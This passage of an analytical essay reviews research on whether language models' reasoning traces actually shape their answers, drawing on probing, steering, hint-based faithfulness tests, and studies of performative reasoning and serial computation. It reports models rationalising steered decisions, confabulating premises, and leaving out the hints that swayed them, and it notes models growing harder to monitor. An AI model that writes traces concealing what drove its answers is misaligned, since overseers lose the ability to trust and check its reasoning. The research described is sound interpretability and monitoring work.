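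Kim and colleagues also examined how the dialogue arises by taking a small model that had not been trained to follow instructions and rewarding it on Countdown for correct answers and for using the right format. Over 250 steps, its accuracy rose from almost nothing to about 58%. Its traces also came to contain more questions and more conflict between perspectives, though neither was rewarded. Early on it tried combinations mechanically. By step 120 it was writing remarks such as "Again no luck" and referring to itself as "we", which Kim and colleagues interpret as two personas recognising that they are a group. Mathematicians who work alone also write "we", so the pronoun is weak evidence for that reading. The growth of the dialogue is good evidence for Leibo and colleagues' view that deliberation is a learned habit, and it suggests that a model can acquire the habit because the habit leads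 to right answers.

Other copies of the model first learned to imitate either dialogues or monologues that solved the same problems. After 40 steps of reward training, the copies that learned from dialogues solved about 38% of the puzzles, compared with 28% for those that learned from monologues. The model that had learned from neither eventually caught up with the dialogue group, and by then it was also writing dialogue.

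These traces resemble Archer's internal conversation in form, with questions and answers, second thoughts about wording, and objections like those of the advocate in Peirce's courtroom. But arithmetic puzzles have no bearing on the model's own circumstances, so the talk is closer to that of someone assembling furniture. In Archer's account, one person takes both sides of the conversation and then has to live with the decision, whereas none of the voices that Gemini identified has anything at stake. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether a trace simulates a group of people or a single mind imagining a group.

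A model can also produce a dialogue after its answer is already fixed, in which case the dialogue doesn't affect the answer. This is unlikely for most of the Countdown puzzles, because adding surprise to the model's reasoning doubled its accuracy, which would be hard to explain if its answers had been fixed in advance. But it may happen on problems that the model could have answered immediately.

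## Decisions that can be read before the reasoning begins

If a model settles on an answer before it writes a reasoning trace, researchers may be able to find that answer in its activations. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) looked for such early decisions in two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They studied the decision whether to call a tool, an outside program such as a weather service that a model can use by writing a command. The model reads a request and a list of tools, writes a trace, and then either calls a tool or replies in words.

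The requests came from two benchmarks. In When2Call, a tool call is the right response to about 57% of requests. For the others, the model should answer directly, ask for missing information, or say that the tools cannot help. Esakkiraja and colleagues built the other from parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). It combines simple requests that a tool can meet with requests that match none of the available tools.

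### Reading and steering the decision

Esakkiraja and colleagues recorded each model's activations just before the first word of the trace and noted whether the model went on to call a tool. They used these records to train a probe, which gives each number in the activations a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

p(tool) = σ(w · h)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe was tested on cases kept out of its training. Its score, called AUROC, is the chance that it ranks a random case that ended in a tool call above a random case that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Using activations from before the trace began, the probe scored above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks.

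Probes trained early in the trace did worse than those trained before it, with a dip about 5% of the way through, but probes trained at the end were almost perfect. The predictions before the trace and at its end agreed in over 80% of cases.

Esakkiraja and colleagues then used steering to test whether the early activations also cause the decision. They averaged the activations over the cases that ended in a tool call, did the same for the other cases, and took the difference:

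v = μ₊ − μ₋

h′ = h + αv

Adding the direction v pushes the model towards a tool call, subtracting it pushes the model away, and α sets the strength. On this formula, α = 1 would turn the average no-tool case into the average tool case. The experiments used much stronger pushes, of 4, 8 and 12, and up to 30 for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL. Esakkiraja and colleagues summarise the share of decisions that flipped as 7% to 79%. The strongest pushes gave these results, each from 100 cases:

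| Model and benchmark | Flipped towards a tool call | Flipped away from a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 62% (29% with no trace) | 49% (18% with no trace) |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 53% (27% with no trace) | 26% (20% with no trace) |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 21% | 11% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 79% | 58% |

A direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so the effect does not come merely from disturbing the model.

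In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model wrote in its trace that it had no way to play audio, and offered to adjust the volume instead. The probe had estimated the probability of a tool call at 0.16. With steering towards a tool call, the model again wrote that the request was about music, not volume. It then wrote that the user might be asking for a volume change, since that was the only tool available, and set the volume to 100.

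This looks like rationalization, and it was common. Two other language models served as judges, comparing the steered responses with the originals. Of Qwen3-4B's 62 flips towards a tool call on When2Call, the judges agreed on how to classify 58. In 53 of these, the model invented support for the call, such as a default setting or a wish that the user never expressed. In the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it, as with "Baby Shark".

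Steering sometimes failed. When a user asked for an application's name and version, the steered model began its trace by writing that it needed a weather function, which was not on the list. It then went through the tools one by one and correctly concluded that none would help.

### The argument from predictability

Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that reasoning models can encode an action before they begin to deliberate in text. Their results don't support the stronger conclusion that this deliberation makes no difference.

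A conclusion can be predictable and still depend on reasoning. Someone who has seen a firm's accounts can predict what its accountant will say about the year's profit, but the accountant still has to add up the figures. A probe differs from this forecast because it uses the model's own activations. But those activations also contain information about the prompt, and in these benchmarks the prompt often determines whether a tool fits. On BFCL especially, a probe that detected only whether a tool matched the request would predict most decisions. A classifier that used only the wording of the prompt would be a useful comparison.

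The steering experiment changes the decision while the prompt stays the same, which seems to avoid this problem, but it doesn't isolate a decision made before the reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues applied the steering from the processing of the prompt to the end of the response, so every word of the trace came from altered activations.

Steering Qwen3-4B towards a tool call flipped 62% of cases on When2Call with a trace and 29% without one, which suggests that the trace contributed to the flips. If the decision were fixed in advance and the trace had no effect on it, the two rates should be about equal. The model may have reasoned its way towards the steered decision, much as Leibo and colleagues' gun control supporter uses her skill with numbers to reach the answer she prefers. Or steering may have had more effect because the model wrote more words under it. To separate these explanations,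 researchers could steer the model only while it processes the prompt, or paste a steered trace into the unsteered model and see what it does next.

The early and late predictions may differ in as many as a fifth of cases, and there were more such cases in GPT-OSS-20B, a third model that Esakkiraja and colleagues probed but did not steer. In some of these cases the trace may have overridden an early inclination, and in others the probe may have misread the activations. Some differences are also due to chance, because if a model calls a tool in 70% of its runs on a prompt, even a probe that reads this tendency perfectly will be wrong about the other 30%. The dip early in the trace is also ambiguous. The model may have become less decided, or it may have been restating the request and representing the decision in a form that the probe could not read.

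The opposition test, which compares the model's actions with and without a trace, avoids these difficulties. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) ran it on four reasoning models that had to decide whether to refuse requests, some harmful and some harmless. Their probe predicted refusal from the first token of the trace with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. They also sampled 32 responses to each request with a trace and 32 without. The majority decision was the same in both conditions for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the kind of request, so traces sometimes overrode the model's trained disposition, but not often. Where they did, no model became better at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones.

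Ri and colleagues also cut traces short and sampled several responses from each fragment. They measured the variation among responses as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share that refused. This measure is 1 if the responses split evenly and 0.19 if 95% agree. The average was already below 0.2 after the first fifth of the trace. Later text sometimes swung between reasons to refuse and reasons to comply, but 71% to 92% of these swings had no detectable effect on the response. The rest nearly always moved the response toward the stated reasons.

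This is better evidence of idle reasoning than a probe alone, but it doesn't show how much the first fifth of the trace contributed. Ri and colleagues add that an early decision isn't necessarily a fault, because some requests are so clear that the right response is obvious.

### Early answers that a trace can overturn

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, call an answer pre-committed if the model settled on it before writing its reasoning. They studied five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, none of them reasoning models. The models answered yes-or-no questions that tested simple logical deduction or asked whether a sentence contained an anachronism (such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima), whether a sentence about sport was plausible, or whether an action was acceptable.

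Cox and colleagues probed the activations just before the reasoning began. They also took 50 correct responses for each model and task and edited the reasoning. In one version they replaced it with an ellipsis, and in the other they had GPT-5 change a few words so that it implied the wrong answer. The averages over the five models were:

| Task | AUROC of the probe | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
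|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.996 | 7% | 68% |
| Acceptable actions | 0.996 | 1% | 18% |
| Sport | 0.91 | 24% | 36% |
| Logical deduction | 0.75 | 6% | 32% |

The anachronism results are a counterexample to the argument from predictability. The probe predicted these answers almost perfectly, and the models hardly needed their reasoning to reach them. Yet misleading reasoning changed about two-thirds of the answers, so the models were using the content of the reasoning. Cox and colleagues describe such an answer as formed early but "held defeasibly". The answer is predictable because the model normally writes reasoning that agrees with its early answer, even though different reasoning would have changed it.

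Misleading reasoning had the least effect on judgements about acceptable behaviour. This is consistent with Leibo and colleagues' theory, which implies that people cannot easily reason their way out of implicit norms. The evidence is slight, because it comes from 50 responses per model, and changing a few words may make a less convincing case about manners than about dates.

Cox and colleagues also steered the models, using the difference between the average activations for "yes" and "no" answers. This changed answers more often than steering equally strongly in a random direction. When a model was steered towards "yes" after being asked whether Lionel Messi could plausibly have shot a free throw, it wrote that Messi was a basketball player. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, because the model invents a premise that supports the answer. In other cases the premises were true but the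 answer did not follow from them. One model restated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then rejected that same statement.

The limes case suggests that steering can change an answer without changing the reasoning. But this steering also continued through the final answer, and Cox and colleagues acknowledge that it may have acted directly on the choice of answer words. Much of the reasoning was also incoherent. In a random sample of 200 steered responses, a judge model classified 108 as having both a false premise and a conclusion that did not follow. Cox and colleagues also caution that the probe for anachronisms may detect a general concept that bears on the question, rather than a decision to answer "yes" or "no", because its direction corresponded to words such as "impossible".

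They tried the same method on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, and could barely steer it. They suggest that reasoning models depend more on what they write. But Esakkiraja and colleagues did steer two reasoning models, and they left GPT-OSS-20B out of their steering experiments because its architecture requires a different technique. The failure may therefore be due more to that architecture than to training to reason.

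### Hints that traces leave out

Researchers can also influence an answer through the prompt. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then again with a hint that points to one answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its trace mentions the hint. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, they reordered the options in a prompt's worked examples so that the correct answer was always (A). According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the answer this pattern favoured, and their explanations never mentioned the reordering.

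Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the test to reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. These figures come from Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, who repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public. Young asked 498 questions and always hinted at a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer, and overall 69.7% of the traces acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it also depended on the hint:

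| What the prompt adds | Traces that acknowledge it |
|---|---|
| A claim that the model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's formatting | 69.9% |
| The answer that an automatic grader expects | 77.7% |
| An answer obtained through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of cases in Young's study, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a judge with a broader definition of acknowledgment. Classifying the same traces another way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Any single percentage from a hint experiment is therefore a rough measure.

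A later rerun, *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (2026), covered thirty models, including recent ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It found that every Claude model still followed such hints, although Anthropic had written that some newer ones used them so rarely that the test no longer worked. All thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Some of that gap arose because models that first missed a question could get it right on a second try without using the hint. Excluding questions where this happened reduced the gap to 19 points. The GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed wrong hints most, and they rarely mentioned the hints, but the judge could read only a summary of their reasoning, which may have left out a mention.

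One of the rerun's transcripts shows how hard these traces can be to judge. DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a hospital should do for a competent 87-year-old woman who refuses insulin. As a hint, the prompt included grading code that marked a court-appointed guardian as the answer. In its trace, the model mentioned the code several times, said it should not rely on it, and concluded that the hospital should respect her refusal. But its response argued for a guardian and chose that option, so the trace's conclusion did not decide the answer. Claude Opus 4.8 judged that the model had acknowledged using the hint, while the older Claude 3 Opus judged that it had not.

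### Idle traces and incomplete traces

When a hint changes an answer and the trace doesn't mention the hint, the trace may be either idle or incomplete. If it is idle, the hint changed the answer directly and the trace had no effect. If it is incomplete, the hint changed the answer by changing the reasoning, but the trace left out where that change came from. Only an idle trace is post-hoc reasoning in the sense that matters for override.

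*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) makes a related point about a model's prior beliefs, which may affect both the writing of the reasoning and the step from the reasoning to the answer. For a hint c, the two effects add up to the total:

p(a|x,c) − p(a|x) = Σ [p(z|x,c) − p(z|x)] p(a|x,z) + Σ p(z|x,c) [p(a|x,c,z) − p(a|x,z)]

The first sum is the effect that passes through the trace, and the second is the direct effect. Suppose a model gives answer B 20% of the time without a hint and 60% with one. Researchers paste the traces it wrote with the hint after the same prompt with the hint removed. If B now comes up 50% of the time, 30 points of the 40-point increase passed through the traces and 10 were direct. If B stays at 20%, none of the increase passed through the traces.

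Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, ran a transplant of this kind on a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They found 40 questions on which a hint giving a professor's supposed opinion made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they picked a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They removed the hint from the prompt and added the trace's first sentence after it, then the first two sentences, and so on, sampling 100 continuations each time.

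The more of the trace Macar and colleagues pasted in, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, and no single sentence accounted for most of it. The hint seems to have influenced a series of small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which these models often use to begin a correction, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning, an idea from an earlier 2025 forum post, *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*.

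These traces pass the difference test because their content changed the answer even after the hint was removed. But Macar and colleagues chose traces that ended in the hinted answer, so the experiment does not measure how much of a hint's effect usually passes through the reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, addressed that question in three small instruction-following models and also found that hints can act through reasoning that never mentions them.

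Zaman and Srivastava argue that critics mistake incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. When they sampled 16 explanations of the same hinted answer, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. Extra samples hardly helped when the hints were hidden in formatting. This shows that a model can sometimes report a hint, but knowing that another explanation might have been more complete doesn't help a reader who has only one.

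Models also sometimes write reasoning that has little or no effect on their answers. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence at a time from the written reasoning of 16 models and checked whether the answer changed. When GPT-5.4 judged whether film reviews were positive, deleting a sentence changed its answer 0.1% of the time, compared with 88% for OpenAI's o4-mini. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) links such differences to the difficulty of the task.

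A low rate on this test does not prove that the reasoning as a whole has no effect on the answer, since a model may make the same point in several sentences. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of a set of school mathematics problems when it had to answer immediately and 96% when it wrote out its steps, yet deleting any one step changed only about 1% of its answers. A high rate is not always a good sign either, since a model may depend on a sentence that a careful reader would not need. MiniMax-M2.5 called a film review negative because of the words "very, very slow", but switched to positive when Basu and Chakraborty deleted its remark that "very, very" strengthened the criticism.

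Omissions from a reasoning trace can matter even when every stated reason affects the decision. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job, giving it the same résumé under names that suggested different genders and ethnicities. The names affected which considerations the model raised. Some of these, such as that a candidate was overqualified, made an interview much less likely. A follower of Bourdieu would say that a disposition had selected the reasons before the model weighed them. An employer who read one of these traces would find a plausible case against the candidate, and would have to compare many traces under different names to notice the name's influence.

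## Easy and hard problems: when the reasoning changes the answer

If reasoning matters most where routine fails, as Bourdieu's remarks on crisis suggest, a trace should change a model's answer mainly on problems that the model gets wrong when it answers immediately. Researchers can identify those problems in advance by asking for immediate answers and checking them. Many of the tool-call decisions that probes predicted before the trace began were probably easy enough to get right immediately, since the list of tools usually determined the decision. A trace can help more on harder problems, and immediate answers to some of these fail for a mathematical reason.

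### What one pass cannot do

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that process text in a fixed number of layers. Each layer works on every token at the same time, using what the layer below it computed. A model with 60 layers can do a huge amount of work in parallel, but it has little room for a long chain of steps that each depend on the one before. Writing removes this limit because each token the model writes goes back in at the bottom layer, so the next pass can start from the last result.

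Suppose that five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and a prompt lists swaps by position:

| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 3 and 4 | C B D A E |
| 2 and 4 | C A D B E |
| 1 and 2 | A C D B E |

A model can write each line of the table using only the line above it and the next swap. If it answers at once, it has to work out the final order from the whole list in one pass. It could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, halving the list in each round. Four swaps take two rounds, a thousand take about ten, and a million take about twenty. Any model has a fixed number of layers, so some lists are too long for this method. Complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that every other method has the same limit. Adding numbers is easier because their order doesn't matter, and a fixed number of layers can add up a list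 of any length.

Earlier work had shown that a transformer without a trace can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which contains what circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can compute. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a trace adds. The answer depends on how the length of the trace grows with the length of the input, n:

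| Tokens written before the answer | What the model gains |
|---|---|
| About log n | Very little |
| About n | It can follow any process with a fixed number of states, such as the cups, which have 120 possible orders |
| Up to a power of n, such as n² or n³ | It can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time |

The gain in the second row depends on the unproved belief about the cups, and the proofs assume a slightly idealised transformer. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results still place transformers without a reasoning trace in TC⁰.

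Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, prove a similar result using circuits, which are made of simple gates that each take one or two values and produce another. A transformer that writes T tokens can imitate a circuit of T gates. At each step, it looks back for one gate's inputs and writes that gate's output.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five items. Without a trace, the models usually scored about 20%, the same as guessing among five options. Models that learned to write the partial results did well. A third group received the partial results as extra training labels but could not write them down and read them back, and these models did not do well either. The advantage therefore came from using the written results, not just from having more information during training.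 Li and colleagues use the same idea to explain an earlier experiment, in which a model that wrote a row of dots before its answer did no better than one that answered at once. The dots took as many passes as the same number of words would, but they carried no result from one pass to the next.

The theorems concern what a transformer could do with ideal weights on inputs of any length. They don't show that training finds those weights, or that a particular trace does this kind of computation. A model can name the capital of France in one pass, but a reasoning model may still write a page about it.

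### Easy questions and performed reasoning

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) call reasoning performative when a model is already confident of its final answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. They studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, many of which take several steps.

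At each point in a trace, the researchers tried to determine the model's final answer in three ways. First, they used a probe to predict it from the activations. Probes that used a single token did little better than chance, so they chose one that learns which earlier tokens to draw on. Second, they cut the trace short and made the model answer. Third, they had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the trace so far and either name the answer it had reached or reply that it could not tell.

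On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were already highly accurate at the start of the trace, long before Gemini could tell where the text was heading. On the graduate-level questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe and Gemini improved over each twentieth of the trace. A gap near zero means that they improved together:

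| Model | Gap on recall questions | Gap on graduate-level questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The gap almost disappears on the harder questions for DeepSeek-R1 but only halves for GPT-OSS, so much of GPT-OSS's reasoning looks performative even there. The forced answers are better evidence about override than the gap, because an answer forced at the start is close to the one the model would give without a trace. On most recall questions, the model also ended with this answer, so the trace did not move it away from its trained disposition.

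The rest of the trace was often unnecessary as well. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident and took the probe's answer, they kept 97% of the original accuracy on the recall questions and used 68% fewer tokens. On the graduate-level questions, stopping at 80% confidence kept the same share of the accuracy and used 50% fewer tokens.

Whether a question is easy depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues also gave the recall questions to smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The probe could read the large model's answer almost immediately, but for models of 7 to 32 billion parameters its accuracy stayed flat until late in the trace, then rose. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion, it began near chance. The small models had to work towards facts that the large model had in its weights. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports a similar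 result for two small Qwen models on grade-school mathematics, which is trivial for large models. When their reasoning was cut off after the first step and they were asked for the answer, they gave it in fewer than 5% of the cases they eventually got right.

A decision can also form late in tasks that involve no arithmetic. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a model choosing between acting and abstaining. Three-quarters of the way through the trace, the probe still predicted the choice no better than a classifier that saw only the text (both had an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.68). By the end, the probe's AUROC had reached 0.976. It may have been picking up a conclusion the model had already written down, but the earlier low scores are hard to reconcile with a decision made at the outset.

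### Changes of mind

Reasoning models often write "wait" or a statement that they have just realised something. To test whether such remarks are a mannerism picked up in training, Boppana and colleagues used Gemini to mark the places in DeepSeek-R1's traces on the recall questions where it backtracked, reconsidered or had a realisation. They then separated out the 215 of 522 traces in which the probe's confidence began at 90% or more and never dropped below that level.

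These marked changes of mind made up 2.0% of the steps in the confident traces and 4.5% in the others. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the changes are mostly genuine, but they go too far when they write in their summary that the changes occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts. If the two groups of traces were equally long, about a quarter of the changes would be in the confident ones, where the model had apparently made up its mind from the start.

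Their test of timing was inconclusive. A jump in the probe's output should come just before the remark if the text reflects a change that has already happened inside the model, and after it if the text causes the change. DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a jump as at other times, but only on the recall questions. GPT-OSS's remarks tended to come before the jumps. The pattern also varied with how many steps they counted and how large a jump they required.

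Two of DeepSeek-R1's traces illustrate the contrast. Asked what "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, although the probe had been over 90% confident of the answer since the end of the prompt. When asked what a line of code beginning `print tuple[0]` would output in Python 3, the model leaned towards an answer that is right for Python 2, and its first round of reasoning raised the probe's confidence in that answer to 90%. At step 38 the model considered the differences between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to a different answer.

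The Python trace is more fully an override than most of the graduate-level ones. When the probe starts near chance, the model has no settled inclination to override, and it arrives at an answer during the trace. On the Python question, the model started with an inclination, which its reasoning first strengthened and then reversed. In a case like this, a measure of uncertainty taken before the reversal would have suggested that no more reasoning was needed.

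### The sentences that matter

Cutting a trace short and forcing an answer can mislead when the problem is hard. A model may have chosen a method that will almost certainly lead to the right answer, but it can't give that answer until it has done the calculation. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, got round this by letting the model finish. For each sentence in a trace, they sampled 100 continuations from just before it and 100 from just after it. They discarded continuations in which the model wrote a sentence with much the same meaning anyway, and compared the final answers using

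D = Σ p(a) log₂ [p(a) / q(a)]

Here p(a) is the share of continuations that end in answer a when a different sentence replaces the original, and q(a) is the share when the original stays. D is zero if the sentence makes no difference to these shares. If keeping the original raises the share of right answers from 30% to 80%, and all the wrong answers are the same, D is about 0.84.

The study used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and ten competition problems, with one correct and one incorrect trace for each. Calculations were the most common kind of sentence, and they affected the answer most when the model had to answer immediately. When it could finish reasoning first, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step affected the answer more. Once the model had chosen a calculation, it would usually have carried it out however it worded the next sentence.

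In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first worked toward 5 × 4 = 20. From the sixth to the twelfth sentence, its chance of finishing with the right answer fell. In the thirteenth it proposed converting the number to decimal first, and that chance rose sharply. The conversion gave 419,430, which needs 19 binary digits. The two answers disagreed, so the model checked its arithmetic twice and found that it had counted a leading zero, since 6 is 110 in binary and not 0110. Forcing the model to answer immediately after the thirteenth sentence would not have shown that sentence's importance, because the model had not yet converted anything.

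This clearly passes the difference test. But Bogdan and colleagues picked problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and no sentence could raise its chances on a problem that it always solves. Their experiment therefore identifies which parts of a trace matter when the outcome is uncertain, but can't show how often it is uncertain. They also did not establish that the model would have answered 20 without a trace, which the opposition test would require.

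### Unclear problems and long puzzles

Models don't always reason better on harder problems. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, analysed what models write on problems ranging from algorithms, with clear goals and known methods, to political and medical dilemmas, with neither. The paper's first version covered 171,485 traces. The technology site The Decoder reported that models used a fairly wide range of techniques on well-structured problems but tended to fall back on working step by step from the given facts on ambiguous ones. Successful answers to the ambiguous problems more often involved other techniques, such as working backwards from the goal or reframing the problem. A follower of Bourdieu would recognise the step-by-step approach as a routine that continues where it no longer fits.

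The revised version complicates that conclusion. It covers 192,212 traces from 18 models and 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud, up from 54. GPT-4.1 marked each trace for 28 elements of reasoning, such as checking a step or setting a goal. Both people and models used fewer of these elements as problems became less structured, so the narrowing is not unique to models. However, models monitored their own reasoning less than people did on such problems.

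On 30 problems that both groups attempted, only two elements were more common in people's reasoning than in the models'. They were awareness of one's circumstances, including other people, and awareness of what one knows and can do. Together these come closer to what Archer means by reflexivity than anything else on the list, but the differences were modest, at about 22% and 8%.

The ill-structured problems were not simply harder, either. Average accuracy was 62% on well-structured problems, 52% on intermediate ones and 58% on ill-structured ones. The last figure is also less meaningful because ill-structured problems have no answer key, so a judge model compared each response with one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written.

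The narrow style seems to be a default that at least the stronger models can depart from. Li, Kargupta and colleagues wrote instructions based on the order of steps in successful traces. For a dilemma, the model had to identify the competing positions, then think of ways to resolve the conflict, then trace where each would lead. With these instructions, the strongest models gained 18.8 percentage points in accuracy on dilemmas and 9.7 on ill-structured problems as a whole. Weaker models did worse with the instructions than without them.

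Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, controlled difficulty more directly by making puzzles bigger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without a trace, and DeepSeek-R1 with a sister model that does not reason at length.

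On small puzzles, the models without traces did as well as the reasoning models or better for the same number of tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models were clearly ahead, and on large ones, both kinds scored about zero. The reasoning models wrote longer traces as the puzzles grew, until roughly the point where they began to fail. After that they wrote less, although most had plenty of their token allowance left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help.

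Part of this collapse comes from the design of the test. Twelve disks need 4,095 moves, so an allowance of 64,000 tokens leaves about 15 tokens per move for both the working and the answer. In another puzzle, pairs of people had to cross a river with restrictions on who could be left with whom. This is impossible with more than five pairs and a boat that holds three, so failing to solve it is not a sign of bad reasoning.

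Small slips also add up, since one illegal move spoils a solution, but they can't explain all of the failures. A model that solved 95% of five-disk puzzles and slipped at the same rate per move on longer ones should still solve about 66% of eight-disk puzzles (0.95 to the power of 255/31). Claude's accuracy was close to zero from eight disks onwards. The 255 moves needed for eight disks fit easily within its allowance, so something other than length and slips must have gone wrong.

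Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi but only about four in the river puzzle, although the river puzzle with three pairs takes just 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due to familiarity, since examples of larger river puzzles may be scarce on the web. If so, the models' reasoning depended on how closely a puzzle resembled what they had learned from, much as habitus depends on how closely a situation resembles the ones that formed it.

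These were models from early 2025. Shojaee and colleagues thought their results might point to fundamental barriers to general reasoning, but that is hard to maintain given later models. In their revised version, Li, Kargupta and colleagues mention the example of OpenAI's 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up. The puzzles remain useful evidence that a trace helps most on problems in the middle of a model's range, and that this range can end abruptly.

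That pattern fits Bourdieu's view that only people in a position to be rational can make rational choices. The models needed reasoning most on the largest puzzles and gained nothing from it there, rather like the casual labourers in Algeria who most needed a plan but could not make one. For models, researchers can specify that position in advance, for example by measuring how reliably a model makes a single legal move and how many moves fit within its allowance.

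### Hard problems without a trace

The boundary between easy and hard problems is also moving. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that let people follow what a model is doing are weakening. One of the tests behind the report measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model in the test solved problems that would take about six.

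This doesn't contradict the theorems about serial computation. A problem that takes a student 40 minutes may need few steps that depend on one another, or the model may have learned a shortcut. GPT-6 Astra also departs from the fixed-depth assumption. The commentary *astra is hard to monitor* notes that it uses recurrent depth, which means it can run activations through some of the same layers repeatedly before it writes a token. OpenAI denies that recurrent depth made the model harder to monitor and attributes the difficulty to the model's greater general ability.

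This complicates the comparison with habitus. An answer given without a reasoning trace is a fair measure of a trained disposition as long as the model can work out little before answering. If it can first do the equivalent of 40 minutes' work, its immediate answer may come from something like deliberation. A trace that agreed with that answer would make no difference to it, but this would no longer mean that the model had answered from habit.

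### Difficulty and crisis

On the whole, the experiments support the weaker version of Bourdieu's prediction, but reasoning stops helping once a problem is far beyond the model. A hard problem is also not a crisis in his sense, because nothing that once worked has stopped working. The farmers of Béarn had ways of courting and walking that suited their surroundings until those surroundings changed. A model that can't track a million swaps in one pass never had immediate answers that fitted the task, and if the theorists are right, no training could make them fit while the number of layers stays fixed.

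A better human comparison is someone who picks up a pencil to multiply two six-digit numbers. School taught her to do this with large numbers, and nothing in her life has been disrupted. Developers likewise train reasoning models on hard mathematics, so these models are in their most familiar conditions when they write a long trace for a hard problem. They are closer to Mouzelis's chess players, who calculate most in the game they know best, than to Bourdieu's uprooted peasants.

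Among these cases, the Python question is the closest to hysteresis. The rules of the language changed between versions, and the model at first gave the answer that was right under the old ones. Its training presumably included plenty of text about both versions, though, so it had already encountered the new conditions. The question was not especially difficult, but it tested habit because a well-practised answer had become wrong. Researchers can create this situation deliberately by changing one condition of a familiar puzzle.

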